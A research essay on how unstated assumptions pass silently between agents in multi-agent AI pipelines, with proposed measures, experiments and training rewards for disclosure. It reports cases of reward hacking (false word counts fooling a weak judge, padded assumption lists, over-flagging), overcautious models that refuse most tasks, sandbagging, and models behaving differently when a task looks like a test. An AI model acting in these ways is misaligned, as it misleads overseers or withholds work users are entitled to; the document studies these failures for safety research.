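The team also used more tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run. Single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat and teams about fifteen times as many, so a team cost nearly four times as much as one agent. ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude* reports that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens, which a single agent could also do up to the limits of its context.

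*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, made a fairer comparison by giving single agents and teams similar computing budgets. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and design. In the four team designs, agents worked independently, reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or both reported to a coordinator and debated. The last column shows how each team's score changed relative to the single agent's.

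| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent | Best team | Change across team designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software issues | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
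| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

Teams did best on financial analysis, where one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third studied operations. They did worst in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed to be done separately.

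Across the benchmarks, adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If this holds for newer models, they have less to gain from working in teams on the same tasks. The threshold is approximate, since the researchers' formula explained little more than a third of the variation in performance. The software results come from only 20 tasks per combination, so the best team's one-point deficit there means very little.

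The study also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents, compared with 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures use token counts to estimate the extra work caused by poor coordination. The teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, so the 17.2 and 4.4 figures are poor evidence of how often agents inherit each other's mistakes.

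The difference between coding and research explains much of the disagreement between Cognition and Anthropic. Research subagents mostly read and report back, a use Cognition accepted from the start, and two lists of board members can't conflict the way two pieces of code can. Anthropic drew the same distinction in its 2025 article, writing that most coding involves fewer parallel tasks than research and that work with many dependencies between agents was a poor fit for multi-agent systems (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*).

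Web research is the closest benchmark to Anthropic's test, but the best team gained only 9% on it with similar budgets. How cleanly the task divides and how large the team's budget is seem to matter more than whether the work is research.

Anthropic's later advice is also closer to Cognition's. Its January 2026 guide, quoted by panicdev (2026) in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*, describes teams that spent months on elaborate systems before finding that a better prompt for one agent worked as well. In October 2026, Anthropic told developers that fewer subagents can improve quality and reduce cost and delay. The balance between using one agent and several could change, since most existing multi-agent systems rely on prompts for coordination. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI expects developers to train models for teamwork directly.

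### What a shared history leaves out

Giving every agent the full history prevents some failures. An implementer can see why the designer chose a limit of three, and nobody has to write a summary that might omit a requirement. In HSC-Bench, models taking over a job also did better with the full history than with a shortened account.

But a history contains only what someone said, read or did. The shop's owner never mentioned double charges and the designer never considered them, so a complete record of their exchange would not have warned the implementer. A single agent doing every job would have started without that information too. There would also have been no separate specification, which was the easiest place for anyone else to spot the problem.

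Zhao and colleagues' newest agents had everything in a single context but still rarely asked questions when nothing in it revealed a second reservation. Keeping the same conversation after an uncaught mistake also made little difference in Cuadron and Gupta's chains, where nothing in the history identified the mistake.

A long history can make an assumption harder to question, because all of the agent's later work depends on it. That is a reason to pair a writer that has the full history with a reviewer that doesn't. For the shop, sending two test charges before writing the specification would have been even less work, whichever agent did it.

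## How can silent inheritance be measured?

A final pass or fail reveals little about what happened at the handoffs. If the designer guesses correctly, the tests pass whether or not it mentioned the guess. If the tests fail, the wrong guess may have come from the designer, the implementer or the tester. *Tracing the Cascade* (Feng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that science agents often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, so a high pass rate can hide many unsupported steps.

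### Four measures

To measure inheritance directly, researchers need a list of the real assumptions in each artifact and a record of what every stage reported, relied on and questioned. A real assumption here is a choice that meets the first three conditions of the definition, whether or not the model reported it.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Disclosure recall | Real assumptions that a stage reported ÷ all real assumptions in its output |
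| Disclosure precision | Reported assumptions that are real and matter ÷ all assumptions reported |
| Inheritance rate | Undisclosed assumptions that the next stage relied on without comment ÷ undisclosed assumptions it received |
| Detection rate at a stage | Undisclosed assumptions that the stage questioned ÷ undisclosed assumptions that reached it unquestioned |

Disclosure precision penalises long lists of trivial choices. It depends on which choices count as important, so researchers should set a rule for this in advance. For example, a choice could count as important if getting it wrong would change a result the user sees.

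The inheritance and detection rates for a stage don't have to add up to 100%, because an implementer may replace the designer's choice with its own without flagging the change. This is neither inheritance nor detection, and it creates a new unstated assumption, so it should be counted separately.

### An experiment with matched designs

The following experiment would measure all four quantities. Suppose a shop owner asks for a daily sales report without saying when the day ends. A designer could end the day at midnight local time or midnight UTC, the international reference time. If the shop is in Amsterdam, an order placed at 23:30 UTC on a Monday in winter falls on Tuesday in local time, so the two choices give different reports.

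1. Collect 50 requests, each with one known open choice between two reasonable options. Two people should agree that the request allows both, and a program should be able to tell from the finished software which one the agent chose.
2. Give a designer model each request and record the assumptions it reports. This gives disclosure recall and precision.
3. For each request, write three designs that differ only in how they treat the open choice.
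4. Prepare two copies of each project. In one, a document the implementer can open shows that the design's choice is right. In the other, it shows that the choice is wrong. For the sales report, this could be an accounting guide that gives the time zone.
5. Give every combination to the same implementer, with the same instructions and a fresh context, and repeat each one five times. That makes 1,500 runs.
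6. Pass the work built from the hidden designs to a tester and then a reviewer.

| Version | Line in the design |
|---|---|
| Stated | Include orders placed between 00:00 and 24:00 UTC. The request gives no time zone, so UTC is a guess. |
| Hidden | Include orders placed between 00:00 and 24:00 UTC. |
| Open | Include orders placed that day. |

The hidden design is wrong in half of its runs but worded the same in all of them, so the implementer can find out whether it is wrong only by looking at the project or asking. The open version shows what the implementer would have done by itself. If the implementer usually picks UTC anyway, following a design that specifies UTC is weak evidence of inheritance.

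The stated version is also longer, so the other two each need a neutral sentence of about the same length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, list this kind of control among four ways to alter what an agent sees. Another is to keep the words the same but change their apparent author. In one experiment they cite, moving a wrong claim from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user, tool or memory raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points. All three designs should therefore reach the implementer under the same label. A follow-up could attribute the hidden line to the owner instead of the designer.

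A program can determine which choice the finished software makes, in this example by adding an order at 23:30 UTC. People who don't know which design the implementer received should read the implementer's messages and code comments for any mention of the choice. The logs should also record whether the implementer opened the accounting guide before it wrote the code.

### A worked example with invented results

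All the numbers in this example are invented, and for simplicity they cover one run of each combination.

The designer reports the known open choice in 15 of the 50 requests. It reports 40 assumptions in total, and reviewers judge that 24 of them, including those 15, are real and matter. The table shows what happens to the 100 hidden designs.

| Outcome | Choice right | Choice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
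| Implementer received it | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Implementer relied on it without comment | 38 | 32 | 70 |
| Implementer questioned it | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Implementer made the other choice without comment | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Tester questioned it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Reviewer questioned it | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| It reached the user unquestioned | 33 | 21 | 54 |

The four measures are then:

- Disclosure recall = 15 ÷ 50 = 30%
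- Disclosure precision = 24 ÷ 40 = 60%
- Inheritance rate = 70 ÷ 100 = 70%
- Detection rate = 20 ÷ 100 = 20% for the implementer, 7 ÷ 70 = 10% for the tester, and 9 ÷ 63 = 14% for the reviewer

If someone corrected every wrong choice that a stage questioned, a final test would record 26 failures. Of these, 21 would come from wrong choices that no stage questioned, and 5 from right choices that the implementer replaced with wrong ones. The test would miss the 33 unquestioned guesses that happened to be right. Those guesses would still be in the code and could cause failures if the shop changed its accounting rules.

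The implementer questioned 26% of the wrong choices and 14% of the right ones, so it seems to have responded partly to the evidence. Equal rates would reflect general caution instead.

Suppose that with the open design, the implementer chose UTC (or its equivalent in the other requests) without comment in 45 of 100 runs. The designer's line would then account for only about 25 points of the 70% inheritance rate, and the two models' shared default would account for the other 45. If the implementer did the same in 15 of 100 runs with the stated design, disclosure would have cut silent reliance by 55 points.

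An inheritance rate of 70% measured on 50 requests has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Adding new requests narrows this margin more than rerunning the same ones, because runs of the same request tend to give similar results.

### Finding the stage at fault from a log

In ordinary work, a developer has no matched designs, only a failed job and its log, and wants to know where the trouble began. The 2025 dataset Who&When tests how well a method can find that point. It contains 184 logs of failed jobs by teams of agents, and experts have marked the agent and step responsible in each. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the job succeed. In the shop's payment example, that would be the designer's line about resending.

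*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called EMFA. It finds the step where the failure became visible, identifies which earlier steps supplied the information used there, and traces where an error entered and which agents passed it on. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This gives up to four possible causes. For each one, a model judges whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure.

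EMFA identified the right agent in 74.1% of logs from a hand-built team and 66.7% of logs from automatically assembled teams. It found the exact step much less often.

| Method | Correct step, hand-built team | Correct step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| A model reads the whole log at once | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| EMFA | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| ReCast | 33.3% | 45.4% |

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a system to recognise the responsible step from a model's internal activity while it reads the log. Two such different methods scored similarly, which suggests that the problem is hard. For a pipeline, identifying the agent matters more than identifying the exact step, since each stage is usually one agent. But EMFA still got the agent wrong in a quarter to a third of cases.

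Incomplete logs are part of the difficulty. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers couldn't reliably find the cause of failure in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because the logs record only what agents wrote, not what they received. In the team's own set of 220 failures, the faulty step was identified correctly 30% of the time with full records and 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. A pipeline should therefore save the exact text each agent receives.

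People also disagree about what counts as the cause. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. By that rule, the shop's reviewer might be at fault instead of the designer. A study of inheritance should separately record where an assumption entered and which stages missed it.

### Replay with the earlier steps frozen

EMFA relies on a model to judge whether a repair would have worked. A stronger test is to make the repair and run the job again. Feng and colleagues did this with 141 wrong or unfinished answers to questions about proteins. Their system replaced false claims in the agent's record with corrected ones, left everything before the edit unchanged, including the agent's memory, and let the agent continue. The agent then answered correctly in 65 cases (46%).

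Some of those successes may be luck, because an agent can do better on a second attempt by chance and the system could try several edits per case. Rerunning the job many times both with and without the correction would address this.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used many reruns to check the judgments of models that read logs. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent and restarted it from different points in each, about 331 times per run. This gave an estimate of *V*, the agent's chance of success if it continued from a given point. The damage done by step *t* is the drop

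*V*(before step *t*) − *V*(after step *t*)

Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, then read the logs and tried to name the first mistake. For 66% of the steps they named, the chance of success did not drop. They named the step with the largest drop in only 7 of their 188 answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

This is strong evidence against relying on a model's reading of a log, but *V* can miss unstated assumptions because it compares a step with what the same agent would usually do. If the agent makes the same wrong assumption on every attempt, its chance of success is near zero from the start, and there is no drop to find. Shen and colleagues excluded such cases by studying only tasks that the agent solved in 2 to 6 of 8 attempts. Finding a habitual assumption requires changing it, as Feng and colleagues did, instead of rerunning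 the agent.

What happens to the steps after the repair also matters. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) changed one fact in the documents an agent had found, let the agent finish, and tested whether different methods could identify the altered search. All the methods received the correct answer to the question. The table covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer.

| Method | Fault in the first search (91 runs) | Fault in the second search (51 runs) |
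|---|---|---|
| A model reads the log | 43% | 49% |
| Repair one search, keep the later ones | 88% | 59% |
| Repair one search, redo the later ones | 92% | 14% |

Both repair methods started with the first search and stopped as soon as the answer was correct, which favours the first column. When the fault was in the second search, redoing everything after the first would often have replaced the faulty result with a clean one, and the method would then have attributed the fault to the first search.

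Keeping the later steps has the opposite weakness. If someone corrected the designer's line about resending but kept the implementer's code, the customer would still pay four times, and the designer's line would appear not to have caused the overcharge. A better way to test a designer's assumption is to correct only that line, rerun every later stage, and compare the results with runs that start from the unchanged design.

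Restored copies of a test environment also need to be checked against the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an environment at 24 points and restored each save several times. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed randomly 5% of the time, and at 20 points when the failure rate was 20%. The saves did not include the position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. Saving that position removed every difference. The final scores had been identical throughout, so checking only the outcome would not have revealed the problem.

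### Could the agent have known?

Planting faults, such as the false facts in AgentCollabBench, lets researchers trace errors to a known cause. But an agent that accepts a planted fault has ignored evidence only if it saw contrary evidence first. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on retail and airline tasks. It used a fault only if the agent had a normal way to see contrary evidence before first using the false information, and it recorded whether and when the agent saw that evidence.

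In one type of fault, a tool reports that it has changed a flight booking when it hasn't. The agent can discover this by opening the booking. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report:

- In 17 runs, it had already seen the unchanged booking.
- In 27 runs, it saw the booking only afterwards.
- In 57 runs, it never saw the booking.

The fault spread 101 times, but only 17 runs show an agent relying on the report despite having seen evidence against it. The models differed greatly in whether they looked at the booking before using the report. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged booking first in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it in 30 runs.

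Small changes to the task also affected this. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the booking back, the agent saw the evidence in time in none of the 115 runs, down from 54, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76.

Seeing the evidence did not always help. In another type of fault, the tool moved a trip's return date earlier, and all 149 runs relied on the wrong date even though the outward flight in the same reply contradicted it. This is closer to the case of an implementer that has the relevant document in its context but doesn't connect it with the design.

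The matched-design experiment needs the same distinction. Suppose the implementer had opened the accounting guide in only 10 of the 32 runs in which it silently relied on a wrong choice. It would have failed to use the evidence in those 10 runs and failed to look for it in the other 22. Both count as silent inheritance, but they need different remedies. If the project had contained no guide and the implementer had no way to ask, the result would show only that it couldn't have known the choice was wrong.

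### What could distort the results

Nobody has a complete list of the assumptions in a real design. AssumptionMiner's recall, for example, is measured against a list that GPT-4o wrote. In the invented results above, the designer reported nine real assumptions that were not among the known choices, so its 30% recall applies only to choices the researchers had thought of.

Two reviewers working separately can provide a rough estimate of how many assumptions both missed. If one finds 20 assumptions, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The two lists together contain only 25, so about 5 are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. The method requires the reviewers' findings to be independent, but in practice both will tend to miss the subtle assumptions, so the true total is probably higher.

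Model judges can distort every measure that depends on reading what an agent wrote. In SSCBench, the best model-based method identified the exact point where an agent first relied on a fault in only 51% of cases. Two of the methods also reported reliance in 16 of 20 and 16 of 30 runs where there had been none. Judges that can run code may do better. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, such a judge's agreement with people scored 0.833, compared with 0.929 between people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Weaker judges tended to blame the task for the agent's failures. That bias would be especially harmful here, because measuring silent inheritance means separating a gap in the request from an agent's failure to mention how it filled the gap.

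Synthetic tasks may make detection look easier than it is. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then adding a fault. When Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna read logs step by step, it found 64% of these planted faults, but only 19% and 32% of the natural faults in the two parts of Who&When. Random guessing also did better on the planted faults, so those logs were probably easier to search, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

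A result can also simply reflect the mix of tasks. In a set of attacks on agents that Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived in replies from online services, but 84.6% of the classified tasks had been built to deliver the attack that way. The first figure therefore does not show that agents are especially vulnerable to such replies. An experiment in which most of the open choices concerned time zones would have the same problem, so the requests should cover many kinds of choice and the results should be reported for each kind.

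Finally, a model may disclose more of its assumptions when a task looks like a test. A very short request with one obvious gap, accompanied by a document that fills it, could easily look like one. Researchers can make the projects larger, leave gaps as they appeared in real requests, and include requests with no important open choice. They can also compare the results with finished jobs in which the client later corrected an assumption, since the model did that work before anyone planned to measure it. If the model disclosed far fewer of its assumptions on those jobs than on similar requests in the experiment, the experiment probably overestimates disclosure.

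## How can models be trained to state their assumptions?

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, which scores many attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on the finished product, a correct guess scores the same whether or not the model reports it. Suppose a designer model always assumes that a shop's day ends at midnight UTC, and this is right in 60% of its training tasks. Its average score is 0.6 whether or not it states the assumption. If the scoring also favours short answers, stating the assumption slightly lowers the score.

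*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu et al., 2026) points out that under such a reward, even an attempt that is unlikely to succeed has a higher expected reward than a safe fallback that earns nothing, such as undoing the changes or handing the task to another model. In a pipeline, the designer may not even be penalized for guessing wrong. If developers score the specification by itself, the wrong guess later lowers the implementer's score but doesn't affect the designer's training.

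### A reward for disclosure

Developers could add three terms to the reward:

*R* = *T* + *aD* − *mM* − *fF*

- *T* is 1 if the finished software works and 0 if it doesn't.
- *D* is the number of assumptions that matter and that the designer disclosed.
- *M* is the number that matter and that it left out.
- *F* is the number of filler entries, such as trivial choices.

The weights *a*, *m* and *f* set how much each entry matters. A grader could count the entries by the same rules used for disclosure recall and precision.

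The payment specification made two important assumptions, that a timeout is a failure and that the provider merges repeated charges. The table uses invented weights of 0.2 for *a* and *m* and 0.05 for *f*. For simplicity, it also uses a 60% chance that the software works, whatever the designer reports.

| What the designer reports | Average reward, product only | Average reward with disclosure terms |
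|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Both assumptions | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Both, plus 20 trivial choices | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Only one trivial choice | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The weights also determine how sure the designer has to be before it reports something. If a choice has probability *q* of mattering, reporting it earns *qa* − (1 − *q*)*f* on average, and leaving it out costs *qm*. Reporting therefore pays when

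*q* > *f* ÷ (*a* + *m* + *f*)

With the weights above, the threshold is about 11%, so the designer could list up to eight trivial choices for each one that matters. Raising *f* to 0.4 moves the threshold to 50%. If filler carries no penalty, the best policy is to list everything.

### How a model could exploit it

A penalty for filler discourages long lists, but it can also penalize useful entries when the grader's own list is incomplete. Suppose the grader's list includes the timeout but not repeated charges. A designer that reports both assumptions scores 0.75, because the grader counts the second as filler, while a designer that reports only the timeout scores 0.80. The reward then discourages the designer from reporting the assumption that will cost customers money. To avoid this, the grader has to judge whether an unlisted assumption matters before counting it as filler.

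A designer can also earn credit by listing safe assumptions. A lenient grader might count "Customers pay in euros" as important because the software would have to change if it were false, even though nobody at a Dutch shop would dispute it. Ten such entries would earn 2 points, twice as much as working software. They would earn almost nothing if the grader weighted each entry by how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do.

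The credit *a* also has the side effect of rewarding a designer for making extra assumptions and reporting them. Setting *a* to zero and *m* to 0.4 removes this incentive without changing the reporting threshold, which depends only on the sum of the two weights. But the designer can still avoid the penalty by writing a vague specification that leaves the choice to the implementer, such as "include orders placed that day".

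### Training models to stop when something is missing

Most of the related experiments reward a model for pausing or asking. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, trained small models to notice gaps in maths word problems. They deleted a sentence with a number in it from each problem, checked that the problem could no longer be solved, and mixed in as many complete problems. The model could answer or reply that it had insufficient information. If it correctly identified a gap, it received the missing sentence and could continue.

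The GRIL training method gives 30% of the weight to noticing that a problem has a gap and 70% to then solving it. The credit for noticing halves with every turn the model takes before asking, and the method penalizes asking about a complete problem. The table shows results for two models on problems with a gap.

| Method | Gaps noticed, 1.5B model | Problems solved, 1.5B model | Gaps noticed, 3B model | Problems solved, 3B model |
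|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.6% | 1.8% | 28.0% | 20.6% |
| Prompt warns of missing information | 45.7% | 21.0% | 81.5% | 54.9% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 64.6% | 31.6% | 90.3% | 62.7% |
| GRIL | 90.8% | 61.6% | 88.0% | 73.5% |

The paper's headline gains are up to 45% in noticing missing premises and 30% in task success. The first figure matches the 1.5B model's lead over the warning prompt, and the second matches its lead over fine-tuning, both in percentage points. For the 3B model, the warning prompt alone produced most of the improvement in noticing missing premises, and GRIL mainly helped it solve the problems afterwards. The models trained with GRIL also raised few false alarms. On a mixture of complete and incomplete problems, they were right at least 96% of the time when they called a problem incomplete.

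The test set is narrow, though. Nearly all the results come from maths problems with a deleted number, and Qiu and colleagues' two sets of general questions had gaps made in the same way. A problem with a missing number can't be solved without inventing one, but a designer can write a complete specification without detecting that it has chosen a time zone.

GRIL also trains a different behaviour from disclosure. Before training, models often wrote "let us assume" and then invented the missing number. GRIL does not reward this, even though the assumption is stated and a reader could object to it. Withholding the reward makes sense for a maths problem with one right answer, but in a pipeline, continuing with a clearly marked guess is often better than stopping.

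Rewarding a model for stopping can teach it to do nothing else. Arora and colleagues trained a small model to cross a maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for an error, and a value in between for going to a safe square nearby. When the safe square was worth 0.3 or more, a standard training method soon produced a model that always went there. Once a model nearly always takes the easy option, it reaches the goal too rarely to learn from its successes. When the safe square was worth only 0.1, the model learned not to use it.

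Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − *c*) log *P*(success) + *c* log *P*(no error)

where *c* sets how cautious the model should be. The logarithm gives rare successes more weight, so training can still pull the model back from always stopping. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, the most cautious version made errors on 8.9% of problems, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training, and its success rate was only 3.1 points lower. It also declined to answer at least 73% of the problems, which would bring most pipelines to a halt. A disclosure reward could fail in a similar way if writing caveats is easier than writing software that works.

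### Rewarding good questions

Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, rewarded a model for the quality of its questions. They trained a 7B model on about 25,000 synthetic conversations with ambiguous requests, such as restaurant bookings. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each question on qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity. The model also earned credit for correct formatting, but none for completing the booking.

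The share of completed tasks still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shrank from 8.1 turns to 5.8. However, a simpler method reached 45.7% by training the model to prefer successful conversations with questions over failed ones without them. Much of the gain may therefore come from the training examples rather than this reward.

Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no penalty for unnecessary questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) proposes a reward that does. A question earns 0.3 if it addresses a real obstacle and loses 0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a resolved point, and the agent gets a final bonus for the share of obstacles it uncovered. Even without the bonus, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of addressing an obstacle. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which covers questions about images,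 also penalises a model for only rewording what the user asked. Developers could penalise assumption records that only repeat the request in the same way.

### When questions are scarce

Limiting how many questions a model may ask can train it to choose them well. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes training an assistant that helps people describe an image they want. The researchers split detailed descriptions of photographs into individual details, hid up to 15 from each, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant could ask as many questions as there were hidden details, and its reward was the share of those details that appeared in its final description.

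With patient simulated users, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant could not ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

In a study with 76 people, the trained assistant's final descriptions also improved on the person's first attempt about twice as much as the untrained assistant's did, measured by similarity to a reference. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per image from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one, but the trained assistant's questions were longer, and so were the answers. A limit on questions may encourage a model to put more into each one, and a limit on assumption records could have the same effect.

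The assistant learned less about when to stop asking questions. When the researchers let it decide, with a limit of twice as many questions as hidden details, it usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. During training it had always asked a fixed number of questions or continued until the user lost patience, so it had never been rewarded for choosing well when to stop.

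The same way of building tasks could be a good test of disclosure. Developers could remove a requirement from a complete software specification and check whether the designer reports how it filled the gap. They would know about at least that assumption without asking a model to list the assumptions afterwards. But the removed requirements would have to include ones that people really leave out, or the designer would learn to report only the gaps that appear in training.

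### Confessing in a separate report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the closest existing method to a disclosure reward. After answering, the model receives a request for a report. In it, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed them, and names any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls. Another model scores the report for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting to a shortcut doesn't lower that reward.

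This separation also removes some of the exploits described above. A designer couldn't get a higher reward by making extra assumptions just to report them, or by leaving its specification vague, because the report's score wouldn't be used to train it to write specifications.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those with nothing to confess, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher.

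In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to score letters whose sentences were supposed to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put false word counts after its sentences, which fooled the judge. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until they reported nearly every failure.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens because an honest admission is easier to write and check than a convincing lie. Once the report says the counts are false, even a weak judge can confirm it. In a later training run, the model more often stated outright that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction, where before it had often said only that it was unsure. Results got worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to underperform. It often admitted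 giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

The argument is weaker for unstated assumptions. A judge can easily confirm an admission, but it has to inspect the work to confirm a report of no problems. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. The shop's designer may have been in that position. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer the report's questions honestly and still omit what nobody thought to ask about.

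The accuracy results in both OpenAI articles cover broken instructions and other bad behaviour, not how completely the model listed its ambiguities. Barak and colleagues also gave the reports to a monitor, a model that checks another model's behaviour. The report helped the monitor in some cases, but in many the monitor did worse with it than with the model's written reasoning. Neither article tests whether a model that takes over the work would use the report. A pipeline could request a report at every handoff and pass on its list of ambiguities, but the benefit would still need to be measured.

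*Split Personality Training* (2026) takes the separation further by training the honest reporter as a small set of additional weights that stay switched off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter therefore can't make the main work worse, but it also can't make the model choose better defaults, so a pipeline would still need something to act on the reports.

### Writing with a weaker partner

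Tandem training comes closest to training for a handoff, because the reward depends on whether another model can continue the work. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had a stronger and a weaker model write each solution together, with a coin flip deciding which model wrote each word. Only the stronger model was trained, and it learned from the solutions that reached the right answer. If it wrote something the weaker model couldn't continue, the solution would probably fail, so the training favored writing that the weaker model could follow.

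The experiment used school maths problems and versions of Llama 2. Before training, the senior model used a special calculation notation in 99% of its answers. The junior model did not use this notation, and after 20 training updates the senior no longer used it either. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the senior alone left the figure at 99%, which is good evidence that the junior caused the change. When the junior wrote in another language, such as German, the senior switched to that language.

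The senior's accuracy fell from 39% to 33% over those 20 updates but stayed above the junior's 24%. Accuracy also fell when the senior trained alone, so the simple training method probably caused the drop.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a newer model, using a stronger training method and competition maths. In the test, the senior and junior took turns writing one reasoning step each. The tandem-trained senior kept 99.8% of its solo score, while a senior trained without a partner kept 94.3%. The two seniors scored about equally well alone, so learning to work with a partner did little to reduce solo performance.

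The team used handoffs between words because a senior could cheat if handoffs came only after longer units. For example, if control could pass to the junior only at the end of a sentence, the senior could keep control by never ending one. In a pipeline that rewards smooth handoffs, a designer could similarly avoid handing over anything difficult.

Tandem training lacks most of the conditions that make assumptions hard to see in a pipeline. The junior model has the full problem and everything written so far, while an implementer in a pipeline may have only a specification. The maths problems also contain all the information needed to solve them, so the senior model has no gaps in the problem to disclose.

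Success doesn't prove that the junior understood the senior, either. The senior might correct the junior's mistakes, or each might solve part of the problem independently. Most importantly, the two models can succeed without stating the defaults they share. In the newer study, the senior and junior started as identical copies, so they probably shared many defaults. If both would assume that a day ends at midnight UTC, stating that assumption wouldn't improve their results.

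### Training the implementer to object

The receiving model needs training too, since disclosing an assumption is of little use if that model ignores it. But if the reward only counts the faults it finds, it does best by flagging every line. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes training a model called Scout to find faulty steps in an agent's log. Scout first learned to imitate written analyses of correct and faulty steps, and was then rewarded for verdicts that matched known labels. During this second stage, flagging too many steps emerged as a way to exploit the reward.

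The matched designs from the previous section could serve as training tasks, since their wording doesn't reveal which ones are wrong. Suppose an implementer earns 1 for software that makes the right choice, and pays 0.1 for opening the accounting guide and 0.3 for asking the user. The average rewards would be:

| Implementer's policy | Design wrong half the time | Design wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
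| Always follow the design | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Always open the guide | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always ask the user | 0.70 | 0.70 |

An implementer trained only on the half-wrong designs would learn to check everything, even where nearly every design is right. The training tasks should include many sound designs, in roughly the proportion that the implementer will meet in practice. Training should also penalize a wrong choice more heavily where it would do more harm, so that the implementer still checks before it moves money.

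This reward has a weakness, because the implementer earns the same amount if it replaces the designer's choice with a better one without saying so. The xv6 project had trouble with agents that changed specifications to suit themselves. The reward should therefore require the implementer to report any change to the design, and it can use the same disclosure terms for the implementer as for the designer.

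### Training both sides together

A literature search found no study that trains a sender and a receiver together on disclosed assumptions. The closest, *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), trains one model both to write handoff notes and to use them. The model attempts a task, writes down a lesson from the attempt, and uses it to edit a short list of tips. The model then makes a new attempt with the edited list, and the score of that attempt is the reward for the edit. The training compares each edit only with other edits based on the same lesson, so an edit can be rewarded even if the attempt behind it failed.

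On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, a model trained only to do the tasks gained little from its own notes. It solved fewer tasks in eight attempts with notes than in eight separate attempts without them. The model also trained to write notes solved more tasks than the first model did with or without notes.

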